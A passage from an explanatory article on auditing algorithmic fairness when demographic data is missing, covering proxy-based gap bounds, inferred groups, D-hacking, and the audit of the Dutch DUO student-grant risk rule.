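where $p_z$ is the share of race a and $h_z$ is the approval rate. For the affirmative-action lender, $p_z$ is 0.7 and $h_z$ is 0.73 in the high-income neighbourhood, so the share can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.70. In the low-income neighbourhood, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.27. Combining the extremes gives gaps from −0.14 to 0.94, so the data cannot establish which race the lender favours or which lender has the larger gap. The income-only lender's range is a single point because everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision.

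The same method, applied to the four cells with the inferred groups as the proxy, gives a range of −1 to 1 for Model 1 and −0.8 to 0.8 for Model 2. The ranges overlap almost entirely. Even calculating these ranges requires assuming that half of each inferred group are men, which someone who has only the inferred groups would not know.

Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap can be narrowed to a single value only if the proxies perfectly predict either the attribute or the outcome, or under a strong added assumption such as the independence condition. They consider that condition unrealistic for typical proxies like surname and address. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, they used county, income or both as proxies for race. The resulting ranges of possible gaps all contained the true gap, but they were wide and all included zero.

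Strong proxies can be more informative. Kallus and colleagues also studied an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. Some genes are closely related to both race and the right dose. Using these genes as proxies, they could conclude that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others. The ranges for Black and white patients, each compared with everyone else, became clearer only when they added medication records to the genes.

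### A real reversal with weak proxies

A reversal like the four-cell one has happened with real records. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, trained several kinds of model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. When they inferred race from surnames, random forests appeared to have smaller racial disparities than decision trees in positive predictions and in equalized odds. When they used the true races, decision trees had the smaller disparities.

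Part of the problem is that the error grows with the quantity being measured. Suppose that, among people of the same race, the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's predictions. Zhu and colleagues show that the error is then at most

$$\delta\,\big(P(A=1 \mid \tilde{A}=2) + P(A=2 \mid \tilde{A}=1)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap and $\tilde{A}$ is the inferred attribute. If 20% of one inferred group and 30% of the other really belong elsewhere, a true gap of 0.3 looks like 0.15. Under this assumption the inferred gap is too small, whereas under the earlier condition it is too large. A constant proportional error would leave a ranking intact, but on COMPAS the error was not constant. With proxies that were right about 69% of the time, it ranged from 41% of the true gap for the original COMPAS score to 51% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. For a logistic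 regression it was 42%. If these were all underestimates, a support vector machine with a true gap 15% larger than the logistic regression's would have appeared to have the smaller gap.

Zhu and colleagues also show that the gap can be corrected by using three proxies to estimate how often each is wrong. Each proxy must be better than chance, and their mistakes must be independent of one another given the true attribute. One version of the correction cut the COMPAS errors to between 11% and 31%. On photographs of celebrities, it cut the error from 78% to 9% when the gender proxy was only 58% accurate, but raised it from 7% to 21% when the proxy was 82% accurate. Three discovered partitions would not usually meet the conditions for the correction, since there is no reason to think that each one tracks sex or race, let alone that their mistakes are independent.

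*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the error in a weighted estimate of a class-conditional gap also depends on how wrong the group probabilities are among the particular people the model gets right and wrong. For example, suppose 200 applicants would repay, half of them women, and a model wrongly rejects 60. The proxies give an average probability of being a woman of 0.5 for both the rejected and the approved applicants, so the measured gap is 0. If 33 of the 60 are women, the model rejects 33% of women who would repay and 27% of men, a true gap of 0.06. Another model might reject 60 different people, for whom the proxies happen to be right on average. The measured gaps of two models can therefore have different errors even when an auditor uses the same proxies for the same applicants.

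Wastvedt and colleagues conclude that the data cannot put a limit on this error without further assumptions, and propose calculating the gap for a range of plausible errors instead. Changes in the population are another difficulty. In *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jaenich (2025) notes that simply counting inferred labels becomes unreliable when new data differ from the proxy's training data, and develops an estimator meant to withstand such shifts.

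Wang and colleagues view inferred demographics more favourably in their survey, as still valuable for assessing fairness despite their errors. That is reasonable when the proxy is accurate and the disparity is large. Ranking models requires more accuracy, because the errors have to be smaller than the differences between the models.

### New groups for every model

Unlike a fixed proxy, an algorithm that discovers new groups for each model can produce groups that separate a spurious feature well for one model and badly for another, so the models' gaps are on different scales.

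On the bird pictures, Ghaznavi and colleagues found that the share of birds on the wrong background differed between EIIL's two groups by about 0.17 for one class and 0.51 for the other. Suppose the groups inferred for two different models differed by these amounts. If the first model uses the background for 30% of the pictures and its groups differ by 0.51, its class-conditional gap is about 0.15. If the second uses the background for 80% and its groups differ by 0.17, its gap is about 0.14. The second model therefore ranks above the first, even though it relies on the background far more.

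The separation can also depend on the model in a systematic way. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate what share of a model's mistakes come from minority cases, such as waterbirds on land. Let $\rho$ be the share of all cases where the spurious feature matches the label, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the prediction departs from what that feature suggests. The share is

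$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, minority cases make up 72% of the mistakes, though they are only 5% of the data. If $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.2, their share of the mistakes drops to 17%. So when a model follows the background less closely, a group made from its mistakes is a much poorer guide to the background.

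When the search for groups is unrestricted, the gap doesn't even appear to rank models. The search can put a model's mistakes in one group and its correct answers in the other, which gives a class-conditional gap of 1 whether the model made ten mistakes of each kind or a thousand.

### Groups from one reference model

Using the same groups for every candidate puts the gaps on a common scale, but the ranking can depend on which model the groups came from. Suppose two models each misclassify a random 10% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one group is the first model's mistakes and the other is its correct answers, the first model has a class-conditional gap of 1 and the second has a gap near 0. If the groups come from the second model instead, the gaps are swapped. A company that derived the groups from its current model could make almost any replacement look like an improvement.

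The effect is weaker when the groups reflect a feature in the data instead of individual mistakes, but the ranking is still biased because it penalises only the use of the reference model's shortcut. If the reference model relied on the background of animal pictures, a candidate that uses only the time of day can have a gap of 0, as in the earlier example with two shortcuts. A candidate that uses the background for a tenth of the pictures has a gap of 0.1 and ranks lower.

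This is less of a problem for Creager and colleagues' purpose, which was to train a new model without the reference model's weakness. On the bird pictures, doing so raised worst-group accuracy by 18% and lowered average accuracy by only 1%. They did not use such groups to discover a model's performance discrepancies, and left that for future work.

### How a search creates gaps

Some gap will appear between almost any two samples. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to half of all cases, and a split puts 500 cases on each side without any true difference between them. The standard error of the gap is

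$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.032.$$

The absolute value of the observed gap averages about 0.025. If an algorithm tries 100 independent splits and keeps the largest gap, the average rises to about 0.09. A tolerance of 0.05 would flag a single random split about one time in nine, but it would flag the largest gap from 100 splits almost every time.

| Independent splits tried | Average largest gap, 50 cases a side | Average largest gap, 500 cases a side |
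|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Actual searches adjust the groups gradually to suit their objective rather than trying independent splits, and the more freedom they have, the closer they can get to a gap of 1. A model will therefore tend to rank lower simply because its search was longer or its test set was smaller. Recomputing the gap on new cases removes this inflation, provided the rule for assigning groups does not depend on the model's predictions for those cases.

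A pattern can look meaningful even without a search. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested a face recognition model on groups defined by the first letter of people's names. At one threshold, accuracy fell steadily from 0.90 for A–F to 0.83 for S–Z. Alsayed chose these groups as a controlled test and does not treat them as demographic. But if they were labelled "cluster 1" to "cluster 4", the same figures could easily be mistaken for evidence of unfairness.

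The number of groups matters too, because sampling error inflates summary measures such as the variance and the largest rate minus the smallest. For the variance, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the inflation. If $Y_k$ is the observed rate in group $k$, $\mu_k$ the true rate and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2.$$

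Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everyone. If 5,000 people form five equal groups, the difference between the highest and lowest observed accuracy averages about 0.03. If the same people form 100 groups of 50, it averages about 0.28. If an algorithm finds five groups for one model and 100 for another, ranking the models by this gap could put them in the wrong order even if neither has a real disparity.

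Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects the variance, but bootstrapping, the usual way to add a margin of error, introduces more error. It recalculates a statistic on many random resamples of the data, and each resample adds its own sampling error. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time never contained it, even with the correction applied. When Lum and colleagues also allowed for the extra error, the intervals contained the true variance at least 99% of the time.

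The correction changed the conclusion on real data. For a model that predicted high incomes, ordinary intervals indicated differences in the true-positive rate between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. However, the correction applies to groups chosen without looking at the predictions. It doesn't account for an algorithm that selected the groups because the gap between them was large.

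### D-hacking

Choosing the model with the smallest observed gap tends to make its gap look smaller than it is, whereas searching over groups makes gaps look larger. If 20 models all have a true gap of 0.10 and a developer tests each on its own sample of 500 people from each group, the smallest observed gap will average about 0.04.

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this problem discrimination-hacking, or D-hacking. A developer selects a model that looks less discriminatory on the data at hand, but the advantage does not carry over to other people. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until a result looks statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate, but a well-meaning developer who tests many models can also do it by accident.

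Black and colleagues trained four types of model to reduce the difference in positive predictions between women and men. They repeated this on ten random splits of each dataset into training and test data. The table compares the average gap with the gap on the one split where logistic regression looked best.

| Model | Boston mortgages, average | Boston mortgages, one division | German credit, average | German credit, one division |
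|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 5.0% |

Logistic regression had the largest gap on average on both datasets, but the smallest on the selected divisions. It was also about as accurate as the alternatives on the selected division of the mortgage data, so the developer would have seen no sign of a problem in the results.

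Rankings also changed when models were tested on a different population. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage applications from one part of Boston and tested them on applications from another. Logistic regression's gap rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. On American census data, the support vector machine had the smallest gap of the four models on the original population (3.3%) but the second largest on the new one (11.5%).

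All of these comparisons used recorded gender. With inferred groups, the developer can also choose the reference model, the number of groups and the random starting point of the search. This gives the developer more ways to get a misleading result, such as trying several partitions and reporting the one with the smallest gap. An outsider cannot recompute that gap without knowing how the groups were formed.

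### Do the rankings agree in practice?

Studies that use inferred groups to choose between versions of a model offer some encouraging evidence. Ghaznavi and colleagues selected their settings by accuracy in EIIL's worst group, and also ran the same procedure using true group labels to select them. The table gives the final model's worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Selection with inferred groups | Selection with recorded groups |
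|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Celebrities' hair colour | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| Cars | 82.1% | 83.5% |

These differences are no larger than the variation between runs. But on the birds, results varied much more when the groups were inferred (a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 0.3), so any single choice was less dependable. Ghaznavi and colleagues did not apply the method to toxic comments or MNLI, where EIIL's groups hardly differed in their share of minority cases.

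Inferred groups can even work better than recorded ones for selecting models when the recorded groups cover the wrong attribute. Ghaznavi and colleagues made pictures with two shortcuts, the colour of the lower half and whether it showed a digit or an item of clothing. The recorded groups covered only the second shortcut. Selecting models with inferred groups led to higher accuracy on the worst combination of the two shortcuts.

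This was a fairly easy test of ranking, because the candidates were all versions of one network with the same features. The researchers also ranked them by worst-group accuracy, which a model cannot improve by doing equally badly for everyone. But a model can reduce the gap that way, so ranking by the gap would put a model that approved every applicant first.

Pezeshki and colleagues report a similarly close match on four benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4% with XRM's groups, 80.6% with groups labeled by people, and 67.3% with neither. But they used the groups for both training and selection, so these figures don't separately measure how well the inferred groups work for ranking candidates.

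Garg and colleagues come closer to measuring agreement directly. Their classifier is a tree that repeatedly separates cases it gets right from cases it gets wrong, and the branches serve as inferred groups. On the bird pictures, 82% of landbirds on water ended up in the "hard" branches. To decide when to stop adding levels, they track the lowest accuracy across these groups on validation data, which they report closely follows the true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks. This supports using inferred groups to choose between stages of one model, but the result does not extend to comparing different models, because each model has its own branches.

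There is less evidence for groups of people. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) clustered users of recommender systems by their behaviour. The clusters matched the users' recorded attributes better than random groups did, but less well than a language model's guesses did. Such a partial match makes the multiplier in the earlier formula larger than zero, but it does not show that the independence condition holds.

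No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked separately trained models by their gaps between inferred groups and compared that ranking with one based on recorded groups. Recent methods still tend to rely on recorded groups when choosing between models. *ProME*, from August 2026, infers its training groups without labels but uses validation data with recorded groups to compare candidates, tune the classifier and choose the final model.

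## What can an auditor without demographic data conclude?

An auditor without demographic data can show that a system treats some kinds of people differently, but needs outside data to show whether those people belong to a protected group. In the audit of Dutch student grants, researchers clustered students without demographic data. Official figures on the students' backgrounds also existed, so we can check how close the clusters alone would have come to the right answer.

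### A risk rule with three factors

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a score to help decide which students to check for misuse of a grant. The grant was for students who lived away from their parents, and some students claimed it without living at the address they had given. Holstege and colleagues print the whole rule:

$$\text{score} = R_1 \times (R_2 + R_3).$$

$R_1$ ranges from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education. $R_2$ ranges from 5 to 120 and is higher for younger students and those who live closer to their parents. $R_3$ adds at most 30 points for some older students, depending on how old they were when they registered at their own address. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

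For example, two 21-year-olds who both live 7 km from their parents and get no adjustment each have an $R_2$ of 55. The one on a low-level vocational course scores 66, which is high risk, and the one at university scores 44, which is medium.

The rule does not mention ethnicity or country of birth. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that the factors were based on "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification.

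The case became public in 2023. According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO commissioned to investigate, lawyers had told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had helped had a migration background. The figure justified an investigation, but students who go to a lawyer are not a random sample, and one could not tell from it which step of the process was responsible. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

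### How the clustering works

Holstege and colleagues used *bias-aware hierarchical clustering*, a method that Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya had developed for recommender systems. It needs people's features and an outcome to compare, in this case whether the rule marked a student as high risk. It works as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one where the outcome varies most. For a yes/no outcome, this is the cluster where the share of "yes" is closest to half.
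3. Split that cluster in two by the students' features.
4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough and at least one part has an average outcome no lower than that of the whole cluster.
5. Repeat until no cluster is left to try or the method reaches a set number of rounds.

The features were type of education, age band and distance band, the same three that the rule mainly uses. For step 3, the researchers used *k-modes*, which describes each cluster by the most common value of each feature. The method places each student in the cluster whose description differs least from the student's record, updates the descriptions and repeats.

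Despite its name, the method hardly searched here for the groups that the system treats most differently. In the published pseudocode, the second condition in step 4 never rules out a split, because the average of a whole cannot exceed the averages of both its parts. The researchers also allowed 1,000 rounds, enough to try every cluster, so the order in step 2 made no difference. The risk marking could therefore affect the clusters only through the minimum size. Holstege and colleagues chose this size from four options, looking for clusters with similar outcomes within them and different outcomes between them.

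So the clusters were mostly groups of similar students. This makes the gap between them less likely to be an artefact of the search than the gaps that EIIL and similar methods produce. It also means the method could easily miss a small group that the rule treated badly.

### Testing the differences on other students

The original method did not test whether a difference between clusters was real. Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the students and kept the other 20% for testing, so the search could not inflate the differences. They assigned each held-out student to the nearest cluster, then used Pearson's chi-squared test to compare the share marked high risk inside each cluster with the share outside it.

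The three clusters required three tests, so the researchers also applied the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, a test counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 1.7%.

These choices were checked on artificial data with five groups of people and no real differences between them. The clusters differed substantially when measured on the data used to form them, but not on held-out data. Without the Bonferroni correction, the tests still gave false positives far more than 5% of the time. The correction fixed this but made the tests miss more real differences.

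In another simulation, a classifier trained on labels that were equally common in every group still made predictions that differed between clusters, because both the predictions and the clusters depend on the features. The difference was often significant under an ordinary test, but not under a *permutation test*, which shuffles the labels many times to see what gaps arise when features and labels are unrelated. The right test depends on whether the auditor cares about any difference in predictions or only about differences beyond those that arise by chance in training.

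The main analysis covered the 214,599 students in 2014 whose distance from their parents was known.

| Cluster | Students | Marked high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, often living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Often students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More often vocational students and students living near their parents |

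All three clusters differed significantly from the rest on the held-out data. The difference was large for cluster 3, at 49.5% inside and 14.0% outside. It was only about two points for cluster 2, at 18.9% inside and 20.8% outside. With 42,920 held-out students, even that small difference gave a p-value of about two in a million, so the p-values are little help in judging which differences matter.

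### How the clusters compare with the official figures

The figures in the fourth column of the table come from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, rather than from the clustering. It had published the share of students with a non-European migration background (born outside Europe, or with at least one parent born there) for each combination of education, age and distance. Everyone with the same combination falls in the same cluster, so the researchers could average these shares over the combinations in each cluster. Without the published shares, they would have known only that the rule often marked vocational students who lived near their parents, which is clear from the rule itself.

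The table allows a rough estimate of the gap that matters, which is the one between students of different backgrounds. If the rule marked students within each cluster as high risk equally often whatever their background, it would have marked about 28% of students with a non-European background and 18% of the others, a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap between clusters 1 and 3 is 47 points, nearly five times as large.

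The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumption. Without it, Kallus and colleagues' limits for combined datasets allow any gap from 25 points in favour of students with a non-European background to 87 points against them, so even an auditor who knew the exact make-up of each cluster could not have been sure of the direction of the gap.

Official figures give a more direct answer. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("preventing bias", 2024) reports that students with a non-European background made up 22.0% of the 248,650 grant recipients in 2014 but 36.0% of those marked high risk. The rule marked them 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Combining these shares with the cluster figures gives the following approximate gaps.

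| Comparison, 2014 | Gap in the share marked high risk |
|---|---|
| Cluster 3 and cluster 1 | 47 points |
| By background, if marking did not depend on background within clusters | 10 points |
| By background, among the students in the clusters | 22 points |
| By background, among all recipients | 14 points |

The clusters gave the right direction, but neither figure based on them was close to 22. The remaining 12 points or so must come from differences within the clusters, probably because three clusters are too coarse. Within a cluster, students who live closest to their parents tend to get higher scores and are also more likely to have a non-European background. An auditor could remove most of this error by using all 160 combinations of the three features as groups, because the score depends on almost nothing else. This works only if the rule is simple and official figures are available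 for every combination.

### What the clusters left out

The last two rows of the table differ because of 34,050 students for whom DUO had no distance. They got a score of zero, so the rule could not mark them as high risk. Holstege and colleagues left them out of the clustering. By the figures above, about 40% of them had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit explains that DUO more often lacked the parents' address for students born outside Europe, including refugees.

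In 2019 the same exclusion changed the direction of the result. Holstege and colleagues found two clusters that year. In one, 17% of students were marked high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%, a pattern that resembles the one from 2014. Among all recipients, however, Algorithm Audit found that students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to be marked high risk as students of Dutch origin. Among the students the rule scored, a rough calculation still gives a gap of about 14 points against those with a non-European background. Both results are correct, and an auditor who reported only one would mislead the reader.

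The clusters also depended on the settings. Algorithm Audit had earlier run the method with a minimum cluster size of 25,000 and also got three clusters, with 3%, 21% and 53% of students marked high risk. But the highest-risk cluster had 27,196 students instead of 35,042, and all of them were from the higher vocational levels. An auditor who looked only at that cluster would have missed the lowest vocational levels, where students with a non-European background were most common. They made up 63.3% of recipients there, compared with 13.2% at university.

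Age is another feature that the clusters could not explain. The rule gave older students lower scores, and older students more often had a non-European background, so this part of the rule favoured students with that background. Education and distance worked against them and had a larger effect. Algorithm Audit could separate these effects only because it had the official figures.

The biggest disparity arose after scoring, when DUO staff went through lists of students in order of risk and chose whom to check. In 2014 they chose 2,810 students, of whom 63.2% had a non-European background. Among students whom the rule had marked as high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials caused this, and suggested that work instructions, such as one that excluded student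 housing from home visits, may have contributed. The clustering tool could have used selection for a check as its outcome, but an audit of the risk rule alone would have missed this stage.

Holstege and colleagues also could not compare students who were equally entitled to the grant. They knew the true outcome for only the 3,179 students DUO had reviewed. DUO recorded misuse for 1,240 of the students it checked in 2014, and 86.3% of those 1,240 had a non-European background. But an agency that checks one group far more often will find more misuse in that group. Algorithm Audit concluded that the data could not show whether misuse was more common among students with a non-European background, and that DUO's random sample was too small to determine this.

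### From a gap to a finding of discrimination

Holstege and colleagues state that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself, and that human experts have to assess the results in light of the law. *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, the tool's entry in the OECD's public catalogue, also describes statistical differences as only a starting point.

Without demographic data, an auditor lacks the evidence that links a neutral category to a protected group. Under European law on indirect discrimination, a claimant has to show that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can then defend the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. The European Court of Justice treated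 it as indirect discrimination because more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. The share of women linked part-time work to a protected group, and the share of students with a non-European background provided the same kind of link in the Dutch case.

Without that connection, people in a cluster may still have a complaint. The Dutch government accepted, in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament, that type of education had not been a justified reason for selecting students. It also noted that the general equal treatment act does not cover it. A gap between vocational and university students can therefore reveal a bad rule even if it does not prove discrimination under that act.

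An auditor who has only the clusters can report which kinds of people a system flags more often and recommend a closer look at the features involved. Without some information about the protected attribute, the auditor cannot measure the gap for a protected group or rule one out.

### Ways to get the missing information

A small survey could be enough to estimate the gap. Suppose auditors had picked 1,000 of the scored students at random, asked about their background and received honest answers from all of them. At the rates found in 2014, the sample would have included about 190 students with a non-European background, and the estimated gap would have been 22 points, with a margin of error of about seven. That estimate would have been far more useful than the clusters of all 214,599 students.

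The difficulty is getting people to answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn approached the problem. Only about 6% of its American members had reported their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. The team tried to correct for differences between the members who answered and those who did not. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to estimate accurately.

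*Semi-supervised estimation* also starts with a small sample, but the version in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) is for auditors who know everyone's protected attribute but have few true outcomes, for example because doctors need time to label each scan. Within each protected group, the auditor fits a statistical model to the labelled cases and uses it to predict the outcome for the rest of the group. The estimates remain valid in large samples even if this model is wrong, provided its inputs include the classifier's score and decision.

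In two audits of medical data, the method cut the variance of the estimates by about half, as much as doubling the number of labelled cases would. It requires the labelled cases to be a random sample. It would not have helped with the Dutch grants, because the auditors lacked individual data on background and DUO had not randomly selected most of the students it checked.

Official statistics worked well in the Netherlands because the statistics office held the students' and parents' countries of birth and could link them to DUO's records. DUO and Algorithm Audit asked for figures on 1,401 groups across five years. The office released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. An auditor elsewhere would need a similar register and an office willing to link it to the records being audited.

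The available categories also limit what such an audit can find. Statistics Netherlands does not separately record students whose grandparents were migrants but whose parents were born in the Netherlands, so the audit could not detect any bias against them.

LinkedIn's solution was to measure the gaps on encrypted data. One team holds estimates of members' race, based on surname, location and the few survey answers. Another holds the scores and outcomes of the product under test. Each member identifier is encrypted with both teams' keys. The order of the keys doesn't change the result, so the teams can match records without revealing their lists to each other. For each racial group, the first team then adds up the second team's encrypted values, weighting each value by the member's estimated probability of belonging to that group. Only the totals are decrypted, and the teams delete the individual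 data afterwards.

The survey answers get extra protection from random noise. With six categories, a true answer survives with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+5},$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, for example, about 60% of answers stay as they were and the rest change to another category at random. Nobody can then be sure what a particular member answered, but an analyst who knows the error rate can allow for it in the totals.

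Osoba and colleagues used the system on two of LinkedIn's ranking systems, so the approach is practical for a large company. Encryption protects the data but doesn't make the estimates of race more accurate. The calculation relies on the weighted method of Chen and colleagues, which understated racial gaps in mortgage lending. Both teams belong to LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust the company's choice of what to measure and publish.

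### Objections and legal limits

There are good reasons not to collect demographic data on everyone. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, or use the data for other purposes, including discrimination. Collecting the data can also damage people's trust. These harms most affect the people the measurement is meant to protect, and they grow the more data an organisation collects and the longer it keeps it. For this reason, LinkedIn rejected designs that kept a permanent table of members' races, even if the table was encrypted or contained deliberate errors.

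These objections apply more strongly to storing data than to measuring gaps. A one-off random survey or a set of official totals creates much less risk than a permanent record of everyone's ethnicity. Osoba and colleagues also point out that without any measurement, important biases would stay hidden.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not among them, so missing data on sex is often more a practical problem than a legal one. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows organisations to process special categories when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Holstege and colleagues call this a potential exception because it is unclear how the two laws fit together. An auditor should not treat it as general permission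 to collect data on ethnicity.

Wang and colleagues point to US consumer credit, where lenders have to avoid discrimination without collecting or using applicants' race or sex. Mortgages are an exception, so researchers could test proxies for race on mortgage records. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An auditor has to check before starting one whether the city's current rules accept inferred demographics. If a law requires results by race or sex, an auditor cannot produce them from clusters with no named attribute.

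Another option is to stop using risk profiles. In 2026, a Dutch state commission advised the government to check people at random or check everyone, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Random checks would also give auditors outcomes that do not depend on earlier suspicion, which DUO's data lacked.

### Reporting the result

A reader can interpret a gap only by comparing it with something. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, shows how misleading a single rate can be. Tomar simulated audits that recommend one of several methods for reducing bias, then hid some of the protected attributes from the methods. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. This sounds like serious damage from missing data, but simply rerunning an audit with complete data and a different random seed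 changed the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. (The reruns also used different samples of people, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.)

Tomar recommends publishing each rate with a baseline from the same audit, the set of candidates it came from, and the effects on combinations of attributes such as race and sex. The report should also include the accuracy of each candidate. One method in the simulations often narrowed a gap between races or sexes, but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points overall.

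The gap between random groups of the same size is a useful baseline for the gap between inferred groups. The auditor also has to explain in the report how they formed the groups. The following paragraph presents the 2014 result as an auditor could have reported it without the official figures. The margin of error and the random baseline are calculated from the published cluster sizes.

The auditors examined DUO's risk rule for 2014. They used bias-aware hierarchical clustering with k-modes to divide the 214,599 students with a known distance from their parents into three clusters by type of education, age band and distance band, the main features the rule uses. They used no separate reference model, and the rule's high-risk markings influenced the choice of minimum cluster size. They formed the clusters on 80% of the students and compared them on the other 42,920. The rule marked 49% of cluster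 3 and 3% of cluster 1 as high risk, a gap of 46 percentage points (95% interval: 45 to 47). Random groups of the same sizes would typically differ by about half a point. The interval does not account for the choice of clusters. An earlier run with a different minimum size produced different clusters and a gap of 50 points. The auditors had no data on ethnicity or migration background, so they did not test whether the rule disadvantages a protected group. They also did not compare students with equal entitlement to the grant, examine the 34,050 students without a known distance, or test how staff chose students for checks. The gap is a reason to investigate how the rule uses education and distance, but it does not establish discrimination, and a smaller gap would not have ruled it out.
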